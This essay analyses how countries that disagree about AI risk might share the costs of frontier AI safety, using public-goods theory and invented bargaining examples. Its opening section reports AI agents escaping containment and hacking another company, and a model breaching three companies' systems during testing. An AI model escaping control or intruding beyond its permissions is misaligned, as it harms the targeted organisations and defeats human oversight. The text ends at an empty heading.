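# Sharing the upfront costs and responsibilities of AI safety among countries that disagree

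## The costs of AI safety and the countries that would bear them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse, or the pursuit of aims their developers never intended. Most of the international concern is about frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time. Making these safer requires research into how they behave, tests before release, protection against theft, and sometimes a decision to wait. These measures take money and time now, while the harm they are meant to prevent may come years later or never. That harm may well cross borders, so a country that pays for safety also protects others.

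In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from the American company OpenAI escaped containment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its model Claude had breached the systems of three companies during testing, CNA reported in *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. By September, heads of government were asking for mandatory tests, common standards and shared incident reports, but they have said much less about the cost of these measures.

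### The parties

A frontier state is a country where companies develop the most capable AI systems, at present chiefly the United States and China. In November 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading and China was second, and suggested that nobody else was close (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Most countries are adopter states, which mainly use systems that others have developed.

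Middle powers fall in between. They have money, engineers and diplomatic weight, but no company at the frontier of AI. Singapore, for example, runs an AI Safety Institute that helps develop evaluation tools. A country's position can change. The French President, Emmanuel Macron, told the UN General Assembly in September that France intends to take part in the race to build frontier models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

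Companies are a separate party from governments because they control the models. A government can promise a safety test, but it needs the developer's cooperation to carry one out. A cost that falls on a company also matters to its home country, which could lose tax revenue, jobs or a strategic lead.

### Five kinds of upfront cost

An upfront cost is what a country spends or gives up for safety before anyone knows whether the harm would have occurred. The five kinds of upfront cost vary widely in size and in how well they can be measured.

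Safety research requires paying scientists to study why models behave as they do and how people can keep control of them. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The fund is small, but two governments and several private bodies are already paying into it.

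Testing institutes need staff, computers and access to models. The British government announced an initial £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that later became its institute. Canada launched its own in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and Australia promised A$29.9 million for one in December 2025. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 budget year. These early commitments cover different spans of time, and current yearly budgets may differ considerably. Even so, they are tiny compared with the industry's spending. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year, some 8,000 times the American institute's allowance. Data centres are not a safety expense, so the comparison shows only the difference in scale between the institutes and the companies whose products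 they test.

Verification, or checking that other countries keep an agreement, would need inspectors, monitoring equipment and probably a way to track advanced chips. It would also need security, meaning protection of the models against theft, because inspectors with access to a data centre could leak what is there. No international inspectorate for AI exists, so there is no budget to cite. When the Norwegian Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed an international AI institution in September 2026, he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year on nuclear inspections in the early 2020s. This is only a rough guide to the scale of the cost for AI, since nobody has settled what an AI inspector would examine.

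Compliance costs are what firms spend to follow the rules and what regulators spend to enforce them. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 comply, or around 4 per cent of the system's value. Checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The estimate concerns products such as software for screening job applicants, so it is a poor guide to the costs for frontier models, where a single evaluation may take a team of specialists weeks.

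The last kind of cost, progress forgone through delay or restraint, is potentially the largest and by far the hardest to measure. Trump said in November that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", in remarks that Frudd quoted. He gave no calculation, so the figure is a political claim, not an estimate. An estimate would have to include at least the benefits a country loses by waiting and the customers it loses to rivals that do not wait. Suppose a new model would bring a country benefits of 100 a year, and the country holds it back for six months. It loses 50. If a rival does not wait and takes customers worth another 40, the loss rises to 90. If both wait, neither takes the other's customers and each loses only its own delayed benefits.

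A country can therefore lose much less by joining others in restraint than by acting alone, and people in the industry have made this argument. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not ask for a pause. Building those tools has an upfront cost, which a country would bear even if nobody ever used them.

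A cost is different from a responsibility, which is a duty to act, pay, report or repair. An agreement might require a country to inspect a large data centre on its territory twice a year and report the findings, while a richer country pays the inspectors' wages and buys their equipment. The host country then has the responsibility, and the richer one bears most of the cost. The host still bears some of the cost, because its data centre may stand idle during inspections and its companies may worry about their secrets. Governments can agree on who inspects and still disagree about who pays. A government may also refuse inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, even when someone else offers to pay for them.

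### The vocabulary of bargaining

A simple example can explain a few economic terms that recur whenever countries divide costs like these. Three households live on a lane that floods. A drain would cost €900 and keep all three cellars dry. It is worth €600 to the lowest house, €500 to the middle house and €100 to the top house, which gets little water.

The drain is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid, and is not used up when one more household benefits. This tempts households to free ride, which means to enjoy the good while leaving others to pay for it. The top household can refuse to contribute and still stay dry, because the drain is worth €1,100 to the other two and they may well build it without help. If the middle household also refuses, the lowest would have to pay €900 for something worth €600 to it, so the lane goes on flooding.

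Each household's fallback is what it expects to get if no agreement is reached, which here is a wet cellar. The surplus is how much better off the households are in total with an agreement than with their fallbacks, after paying its costs. For the drain, the surplus is 600 + 500 + 100 − 900 = €300. How the households split the bill determines how much of that surplus each one gets.

| Household | Value of the drain (€) | Gain if each pays 300 (€) | Gain if the lower two pay 450 each (€) |
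|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| Middle | 500 | 200 | 50 |
| Top | 100 | −200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,200 | 300 | 300 |

An equal split fails, even though it looks fair, because the top household would do better with its fallback. If the other two households pay the whole bill, everyone gains something, but the middle household might reasonably object that it pays €450 to gain €50 while the top household pays nothing and gains €100.

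Fallbacks can also eliminate the gains from a deal. If the middle household already owns a pump that prevents €300 of its damage, the drain is worth only €200 to that household. The drain's total value then falls to €900, which equals its price, so there is no surplus to divide.

A side payment is money, technology or access given to a party so that it gains by joining. Suppose there is no pump and the drain must run through the top household's garden, doing €150 of damage. That household now loses €50 even if it contributes nothing. The other two can pay it €60 and still keep €140 between them.

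Countries bargaining over AI safety don't know how much it will cost or how often the harms it is meant to prevent would occur. A frontier state that believes it is winning the AI race will pay for a safety agreement only if it expects to do better with the agreement than without it. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of the race with China that "We must stay ahead." Most adopter states have no prospect of winning, and without an agreement they must live with whatever systems the frontier states release.

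### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The broadest recent statement comes mainly from middle powers and adopter states. On 21 September 2026, Støre and the Finnish President, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish presidency published in full. Its 22 signatories represent the European Commission and 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at launch, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

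The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure countries in all regions have scientific capacity and "trusted evaluation". They also want UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

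Almost every clause of the statement creates a responsibility, but none assigns a cost. The leaders do not say whether the developer, its home government or a common fund would pay the independent evaluators. Scientific capacity for every region implies a transfer from richer countries to poorer ones, but the leaders name neither the payers nor the amount. UN officials have separately proposed a fund for AI capacity. The vagueness of the statement probably helped to gather signatures. It is not binding and, as Hindustan Times pointed out, it creates no agency or compulsory testing regime. CNA reported that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said such cooperation must also be backed by practical work and pointed to her country's own institute.

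At the General Assembly that week, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for work toward a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for such talks, had already opened in Geneva on 6 July (Brookings, 2026). Other leaders had different worries. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil attacked the concentration of power in a handful of technology companies, and President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea warned that AI could deepen inequality. A government that cares most about access to AI will ask for different terms from one that cares most about losing control of it, even if both favour "AI safety".

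In the same debate, Trump rejected a multilateral approach. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua. His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in New Delhi earlier in the year that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams. These statements rule out American funding for a global regulator while the policy lasts. They still allow a deal with one other country, and the United States made one within days of Trump's remarks.

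President Xi Jinping of China paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists eight points. The seventh establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both governments' wording. The White House version is nearly identical, but it uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange "by" November. Neither version divides any costs. The Chinese list does include a reciprocal tariff reduction of US$30 billion, so the two governments were able to write down amounts where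 they had bargained over them.

The channel costs little, which may be why both sides could accept it. It needs some staff and a rule about when to use it. Neither was public at first. Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), observed that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. On 17 November EconoTimes, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), still found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had described somewhat wider aims. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but added that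 their interests "will not always coincide".

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander recommended that the two countries exchange technical practice instead of seeking anything resembling an arms-control treaty, and that they leave US export controls out of the talks. This makes early agreement easier, but it also rules out one of the more obvious side payments Washington could offer Beijing, which is access to advanced chips. American policy has moved away from offering that access. In the week that Trump met Xi again, at Shenzhen on 19 November, his administration acted to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

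After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes". Bessent reported an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that this appears in no written statement from the talks. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to a Xinhua account relayed by Rediff in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's statement doesn't address the pace of development, and the eight points from September contain no promise to slow down. VOA also quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

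## Which safety measures depend on everyone's contribution

Some AI safety measures would work even if most countries ignored them, while others would fail if a single country stayed out. This difference affects who pays and which countries can demand something in return for joining.

### Four ways to supply a public good

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classified global public goods by whose effort determines the result. Suppose three countries put in 3, 2 and 1 units of effort. If the result depends on the sum of all efforts, they get 6. If it depends on the smallest effort, the weakest link, they all get 1. If it depends on the single best effort, they get 3, and the other two countries' work adds nothing. Another of Barrett's categories, mutual restraint, covers goods that countries supply by not doing something.

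AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduced Barrett's classification with examples. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of efforts, eradicating a disease on the weakest link, and deflecting an asteroid on the single best effort. Not using nuclear weapons is an example of mutual restraint. The last category is coordination, such as adopting a common standard for oil tankers, which countries have little reason to break once enough have adopted it.

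Shared incident reporting depends mainly on the sum of efforts. Each report adds to what every country knows, and a missing country leaves a gap without making the other reports useless. But countries' contributions are far from equal. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much. Similarly, a country with no frontier developer will rarely have a laboratory escape to report, although it may see failures among its own users. Reporting also needs some coordination, because reports are hard to combine if countries disagree about what counts as an incident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests starting with a common definition. It notes that existing databases rely on news articles and miss incidents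 that never become public.

The security of models and data centres is a weakest-link good. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a thief needs only one copy. Strong protection at nine sites achieves little if the tenth is easy to break into. Barrett put securing nuclear materials in this category for much the same reason. A model's security depends only on the countries that hold a copy of it, which may be few at present. More countries become involved as companies run their best models in other countries' data centres.

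A breakthrough in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, would depend on the single best effort, because once one team finds the method, everyone else can copy it. AI Impacts classified it the same way in 2016 and expected governments to make a serious attempt at the problem, provided they were not racing each other. But most research advances through many small results, which add up like incident reports. A breakthrough also protects nobody until developers use it. If the method makes models slower or more expensive, some developers may choose not to use it, and safety will again depend on the least careful of them.

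A limit on training, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a new model, is a form of mutual restraint, and only states able to exceed it have anything to hold back from. One defector can ruin either a training limit or a security agreement, but the temptations differ. A country that neglects security at its data centres saves some money but puts its own models at risk, whereas one that keeps training while its rivals hold back may take the lead, and it gains more the more faithfully they comply. Somebody would also have to pay for checking that nobody was training in secret, so Barrett's classification, which lists no need to share costs for this type of good, is too optimistic for AI.

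| Measure | Who pays without an agreement | Who can hold out for better terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reporting | Each developer that reports, in embarrassment and legal risk, so most report too little | Frontier states, where the gravest incidents are likeliest to begin |
| Security of models and data centres | Each host, up to the amount it would lose itself | Any country that hosts a copy |
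| A breakthrough in alignment | The country or company with the most to gain | The discoverer, until others find or copy the method |
| A limit on training | Any country that stops alone, so probably nobody stops | Any state able to exceed the limit |

Most adopter states appear in this table only as hosts. If they refuse to sign a training limit, they threaten no one, because they could not exceed the limit anyway.

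### Leader, Challenger and Adopter

In an invented example of these positions, Leader and Challenger are rival frontier states, and Adopter uses the systems they develop. A joint testing and verification programme would cost 24 a year and cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The catastrophe would cost Leader 2,000, Challenger 1,500 and Adopter 500, so the programme is worth 1 per cent of those losses each year, or 20 to Leader, 15 to Challenger and 5 to Adopter. All three accept these figures, and for now the programme works equally well whoever pays for it.

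| Who pays | Combined value to the payers | Gain after paying 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 20 | −4 |
| Challenger alone | 15 | −9 |
| Adopter alone | 5 | −19 |
| Challenger and Adopter | 20 | −4 |
| Leader and Adopter | 25 | 1 |
| Leader and Challenger | 35 | 11 |
| All three | 40 | 16 |

No country would pay for the programme alone, but the three gain 16 together. If Adopter refuses to contribute, Leader and Challenger can go ahead without it and gain 11 between them, while Adopter gets 5 without contributing. Adopter can't ask for more than that, because the other two don't need its contribution.

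Now suppose that Leader's and Challenger's companies keep copies of their models in Adopter's data centres, and that the programme prevents nothing unless Adopter admits the inspectors. This makes Adopter a weakest link. If it refuses, the other two lose their entire gain of 11. It could therefore pay nothing, demand up to 11 for its consent, and end up with the whole surplus of 16.

Adopter would probably get less than that. It would also lose its own gain of 5 by refusing, so the others may doubt the threat. Leader has a veto too, because the programme is worth only 20 to Challenger and Adopter together. But Adopter now has the same veto, although it would lose only a quarter as much as Leader in a catastrophe. Whether the others should pay for Adopter's consent, and in what form, is a separate problem.

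Adopter can have this power without being indispensable. Leader and Challenger will pay 24 only if the programme keeps at least 24/35 (about 69 per cent) of its effect, so they will drop it if Adopter's absence removes more than about 31 per cent. A country that hosts a third of the relevant data centres might therefore have as strong a veto as one that hosts all of them.

### Why large countries pay more than their share

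*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why the United States devoted a larger part of its income to defence than its smaller NATO allies did. Its explanation relies only on self-interest, though many people attributed the difference to American generosity or European irresponsibility. Each country buys defence until one more unit is worth no more to it than the unit costs, ignoring what the unit is worth to its allies. The ally that values defence most keeps buying after the others would have stopped, and the others can benefit from what it buys. In the simplest version of the model, the larger of two allies buys all the defence.

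The invented programme shows the same effect if the countries can buy it in two halves, each costing 12. Suppose the first half cuts the risk by 0.65 points and the second by 0.35. The first half is worth 13 to Leader, which buys it alone and gains 1. Leader then pays more than its share, because it bears the whole cost and gets only half of the total benefit. The second half is worth 14 to the three countries together but only 7 to Leader, so Leader doesn't buy it, and all three get too little safety.

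Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States, with the largest economy, spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, with the smallest, spent 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between economic size and the share of national product spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. This is a moderate relationship in a small sample, with clear exceptions. Portugal, for example, had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that Portuguese forces also served a purely national purpose, suppressing the independence movement in Angola. Private benefits of this kind lead small allies to contribute more.

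A contrast within NATO is better evidence. The members paid for shared pipelines and supply depots by negotiated percentages, so each one paid only part of the cost of every addition. In the invented case, Leader would willingly pay 6, half of the second instalment, for a benefit of 7. For the shared NATO facilities, the correlation reversed, to −0.54, and smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income. However, the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of cost sharing, because NATO built these facilities in continental Europe, where the host countries earned money from the construction and eventually owned the facilities.

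Olson and Zeckhauser argued that small countries usually have the advantage when bargaining with a larger ally over who pays. A large country that withdraws its contribution hurts itself most. It also has little to win, because even a generous contribution from a small ally adds little to the total. They insisted that this does not mean small countries ought to pay more. They thought moral appeals would fail anyway, since each country was following its interests, and recommended changing the incentives.

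The theory predicts that the frontier states will pay for most AI safety work. But Britain's initial commitment to its public testing institute was many times the American institute's early budget. That comparison leaves out the safety work that American companies fund themselves. Britain may also value its institute partly for the influence it brings, much as Portugal had its own uses for an army. A more fundamental difference from NATO is that its members faced a common enemy, while the United States and China each see the other's progress as part of the danger. Leader may therefore see its own spending on a joint programme as help for Challenger.

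### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

No world government exists to force countries to keep a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. It must make its members better off, no member should gain by leaving, and no outsider should gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies such treaties with two mathematical models. One determines the number of members and the terms together, and the other treats cooperation as a game that countries repeat forever. In both models, when many countries share an environmental resource, a treaty achieves little more than they would without cooperating.

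For example, suppose each of 20 identical countries can adopt a safety measure that costs it 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. If all 20 adopt it, each gains 20 × 4 − 10 = 70. But any three countries can gain by adopting it together, since each gets 12 for a cost of 10. If a fourth joins, each member gains 16 − 10 = 6, while a member that leaves gets 12 from the remaining three and pays nothing. The treaty therefore shrinks to three members. It holds there because if one left, the other two would not continue, and the country that left would get nothing.

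If the benefit to each country is 0.6 instead of 4, at least 17 countries must act before the measure is worth its cost to them. A treaty of 17 is stable for the same reason, but each member gains only 0.2, and even full cooperation would give each country only 2. In this example, broad membership is possible only because there is so little to gain. Barrett (1999), in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, found that for some problems even three countries can't sustain full cooperation, while for others 200 can.

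The invented countries face the same difficulty. If all three share the cost, Adopter does better by leaving, because Leader and Challenger will carry on without it. A treaty between only Leader and Challenger holds if each pays less than the programme is worth to it, because the programme would end if either left. If Adopter were made a weakest link, its departure would end the programme too, which would give it both a reason to stay and a veto.

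The pessimistic result still holds when countries form two agreements instead of one, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. But Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) concluded in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that a small coalition can become large over time if its members cooperate only partly. Barrett himself later argued that a "broad but shallow" consensus treaty will often serve countries better than a "narrow but deep" one. Governments can also change the incentives. According to Anomaly's review, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, once enough others had joined. Anomaly adds that cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals made that treaty much easier to accept than a climate treaty.

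The small number of frontier states is an advantage for a limit on training. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific fur seal treaty, which had four members, as a success. The United States and China could in principle agree on something equally demanding, but so far they have not. The dialogue and incident channel they announced in September 2026 involve only two countries and still require little of them, so the number of parties can't be the only obstacle. In Barrett's models a country leaves a treaty to save costs, whereas a frontier state might leave a training limit to win a race. Two members would also be enough only while no third state can train frontier models. Any state that reached the frontier would have to join, and could ask for something in return.

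The leaders' September call for control of frontier models is broad and not binding, which is the other result the theory predicts. It may still help with incident reporting, where partial participation has some value. It can do much less for security if a country with poorly protected copies of these models stays out.

### AI safety as a global public good

The argument so far has assumed that AI safety is a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), written by an Oxford-led group that included researchers at Chinese universities, sets out the case for that view and several reasons to doubt it. The paper argues that safety knowledge can spread without anyone having less of it, and that protection against a harm that crosses borders reaches countries that did not pay for it. A company bears the cost of its safety work but captures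 only part of the benefit, so markets will supply too little safety. Unlike safety itself, the computing power and specialists needed to produce it are scarce, and those who control them can keep them from others.

They also suggested that some states may be a "privileged group", with enough at stake to supply the good whatever others do. Leader falls just short of this. If the catastrophe would cost Leader more than 2,400 instead of 2,000, the programme would be worth over 24 to it and it would pay alone. However, a great power that acts independently may intensify the race.

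Blomquist and colleagues applied three of Barrett's types to AI but left out mutual restraint, which may be the most expensive kind of safety and is the one that funding alone cannot secure. They also treated basic safety and monitoring as a weakest link wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, which seems too broad. A badly supervised system that screens job applicants in one country harms people there, but it does not make other countries' systems less safe. The weakest-link description fits better where the harm can spread, as with a stolen model.

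At present, people can reasonably tell the leading developers and their governments to make their own systems safe. Blomquist and colleagues worried that if safety becomes a task for all humanity, those developers and governments may find it easier to wait for everyone else. In the invented example, dividing the 24 among three countries doesn't determine who has to fix a dangerous model. An agreement could keep that duty with the developer and share only the cost of the checks. Blomquist and colleagues also worried that companies would invest less in safety research if others expected them to give the results away.

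Another doubt is that safety research often needs advanced capabilities and may improve them, which they called the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its outputs, could help supervisors catch a dangerous plan and also help engineers build a stronger model. They judged that some work can be kept separate from capabilities, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. They found it much harder to separate alignment research, reliability improvements, and methods for supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check.

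A safety breakthrough that also makes models more capable is more likely to be funded but less likely to be shared with everyone. By Olson and Zeckhauser's reasoning, a country or company is willing to pay for more safety research when it benefits privately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training, improved both behaviour and performance, so developers had commercial reasons to fund it. The same benefit gives developers a reason to keep discoveries secret. The overlap between safety and capability work also makes it harder to measure what each country contributes. Blomquist and colleagues warned of "safety-washing", the presentation of capability work as safety work, which a country could use to claim credit for money it would have spent anyway.

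### What rivals can share

In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much else, and both sides wanted to avoid an accident. To find similar opportunities in AI, Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers of working with a rival. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a way into a shared system.

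They judged that countries could cooperate more easily on verification methods and written protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what all sides already know. Countries could agree on a standard for protecting model weights, for instance, without describing their own defences. Verification usually confirms a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used, so it need not reveal how to build a better model. Infrastructure is riskier because a shared computing cluster can train dangerous systems as well as test them. Evaluations can require methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and a rival could use these methods to improve its own models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" markedly improved their results on many tasks, which is useful to both testers and developers.

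These are expert judgments about risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure the dangers or set out to compare the benefits of each area, so the easiest work to share may not be the work that prevents the most harm. Verification may also let an inspector learn how a data centre protects itself. A rival that helps build the checking equipment may hide a flaw that it can use to cheat. Developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce this risk.

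Leader and Challenger are considering a programme that combines an easier task, verification, with a harder one, testing. They could build the verification equipment together and let each country test its own models with methods it keeps private. Each would then need proof that the other had reported its results honestly. Bucknall and colleagues list such verifiable audits among the methods that rivals could develop jointly.

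## How disagreement about the risk changes what each country will pay

Leader, Challenger and Adopter have so far agreed that their joint programme would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Real governments do not agree on such a figure, and a government that expects less from a programme will offer less for it. But a country can make a low offer for other reasons, and more evidence will not always raise that offer.

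### Four reasons for a low offer

The most a country will pay for a safety measure is:

*risk reduction it believes in × loss it expects to suffer*

For Challenger this is 1 per cent of 1,500, or 15. The 1 per cent and the 1,500 are both the country's own estimates. If Challenger now refuses to pay more than 3, there are four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Risk reduction it believes in | Loss it expects | True value to Challenger | What might raise its offer |
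|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doubts the danger or the programme | 0.2 points | 1,500 | 3 | Evidence |
| It is less exposed | 1 point | 300 | 3 | A benefit other than safety |
| It gives the harm less weight | 1 point | 1,500, which it counts as 300 | 3 | A benefit it cares about more |
| It is pretending to doubt | 1 point | 1,500 | 15 | A credible threat to drop the programme |

A government may sincerely doubt the danger or the remedy. Leader might put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and expect the programme to prevent half of that, a reduction of 1 percentage point. Challenger would expect a reduction of only 0.2 points if it thought a catastrophe was a fifth as likely, or if it accepted the 2 per cent but expected inspectors to prevent only one catastrophe in ten. Reports of serious incidents might persuade a government that doubts the danger, whereas one that doubts the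 inspectors would learn more from a trial inspection.

A country can share all of Leader's beliefs about the danger and still have less to lose. If Challenger ran its banks and power grid on older software, it might lose 300 in a catastrophe instead of 1,500. This difference would not come from a mistake that a scientist could correct.

Governments also weigh the same loss differently. A government that discounts future losses at 4 per cent a year counts damage 40 years away at about a fifth of its size. Another may care more about economic growth or military strength than about the people a catastrophe would hurt.

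Challenger may also be bluffing. If the others accept its claim that the programme is worth only 3 to it, it pays at most 3 for something it values at 15. The offer alone doesn't reveal the bluff, but Challenger's behaviour at home might. A government that calls the danger remote while spending heavily to guard its own laboratories against it probably thinks the danger is greater than it admits. Bluffing is also risky, because if Adopter bluffed too, claiming a value of 1 instead of 5, the programme would seem to be worth exactly what it costs, and the three might abandon a real gain of 16.

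### A sceptical Challenger

Suppose the doubt is sincere.

| | All believe 1 point | Challenger believes 0.2 | Challenger and Adopter believe 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Leader | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Value to Challenger | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Value to Adopter | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| Surplus after paying 24 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

One sceptical country removes three quarters of the surplus, and two remove all of it. Scepticism also changes who has to pay. Leader and Challenger could previously afford the programme without Adopter, but once Challenger is sceptical, they value it at only 23 in total, so it fails unless Adopter pays at least 1. Leader and Adopter value it at 25 in total and could go ahead without Challenger. Challenger therefore pays less but also has less influence, provided that the programme works without it. If inspectors need to enter Challenger's data centres, Challenger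 keeps its veto, and Leader will have to offer it something other than safety.

These surpluses are what the countries believe they would gain. If Leader is right about the risk, dropping the programme forgoes a surplus of 16 a year. If Challenger is right, the programme would prevent losses of only 8 a year at a cost of 24, and Leader would be wrong to support it. The programme breaks even at 0.6 points.

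A belief about who will win the AI race works differently because it changes what a country expects without the programme. Suppose all three countries again accept the 1-point figure, winning would be worth 100 to either frontier state, and the programme would give Leader and Challenger an even chance of winning. Leader thinks it has a 60 per cent chance without the programme. Joining would reduce its expected winnings by 10, so it will pay at most 20 − 10 = 10.

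If Challenger agrees that Leader is ahead, joining improves its own chances from 40 to 50 per cent. It will then pay up to 25, and the surplus is still 16. But if Challenger also gives itself a 60 per cent chance, it too loses 10 by joining. The three countries then value the programme at 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, which is less than its cost. The deal fails because both rivals expect to win, even though their chances cannot add up to 120 per cent.

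### Waiting for the other side to change its mind

Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, showed that two parties with this kind of overconfidence delay a deal when each expects future evidence to change the other's mind. The paper also showed that overconfidence alone, which economists have often blamed for slow negotiations, is not enough to cause a delay.

Suppose Leader and Challenger have 100 to divide. Each thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that next year's evidence will prove it right, and whoever is right will then get 70 and the other 30. Each expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 from waiting. If a year's delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent, 58 next year is worth about 52 now, so neither will accept less than 52 today. Together they want 104, which is more than the 100 available, so they wait. If delay reduced the value by 20 per cent, each would accept about 46 and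 they would settle. They would also settle if each thought the other would never change its mind, because then neither would expect to gain by waiting.

In Yildiz's full model, two players divide a sum, and in each round one of them is randomly selected to make an offer. A player who makes more offers has more bargaining power. The players disagree about who will make more offers, and they revise their beliefs as they see who makes each one. After *t* rounds in which player 1 has made *m* offers, player *i* believes that player 1 will make the offer in any later round with probability (*m̄ᵢ* + *m*)/(*t* + *n*), as if player *i* had seen *n* rounds before the talks began and player 1 had made *m̄ᵢ* of those offers. The larger *n* is, the less each new round changes the players' beliefs.

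Suppose *n* is 10, each player initially expects to make 70 per cent of the offers, and each round of delay shrinks the sum by 1 per cent. By Yildiz's formulas, they agree after seven to nine failed rounds. Their estimates start 40 percentage points apart and are still more than 20 points apart when they settle. They stop waiting because each new round changes their opinions less than the one before. Equally overconfident players whose beliefs were as firm as if they had already seen 100 rounds would agree immediately.

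New AI models and incidents appear every few months, so governments have good reason to expect evidence that will change minds. A deadline may not make them agree much sooner. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011), a review of later work, reports that optimistic players facing a nearby deadline delay agreement until just before it.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI safety badly. Yildiz's players always have something to divide, and they disagree only about their bargaining power. He thought the reasoning extends easily to disagreement about the value of a deal or of the fallback. But if Challenger and Adopter are both firmly sceptical, there is no surplus to divide, so firm beliefs won't produce an agreement. Delay in the model only shrinks the sum, whereas a catastrophe could happen while governments wait. Yildiz also noted that with more than two parties, even lasting overconfidence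 can cause delay. The theorem makes this kind of waiting plausible, but it is not evidence that any particular government is doing it.

### When nobody knows how much safety is enough

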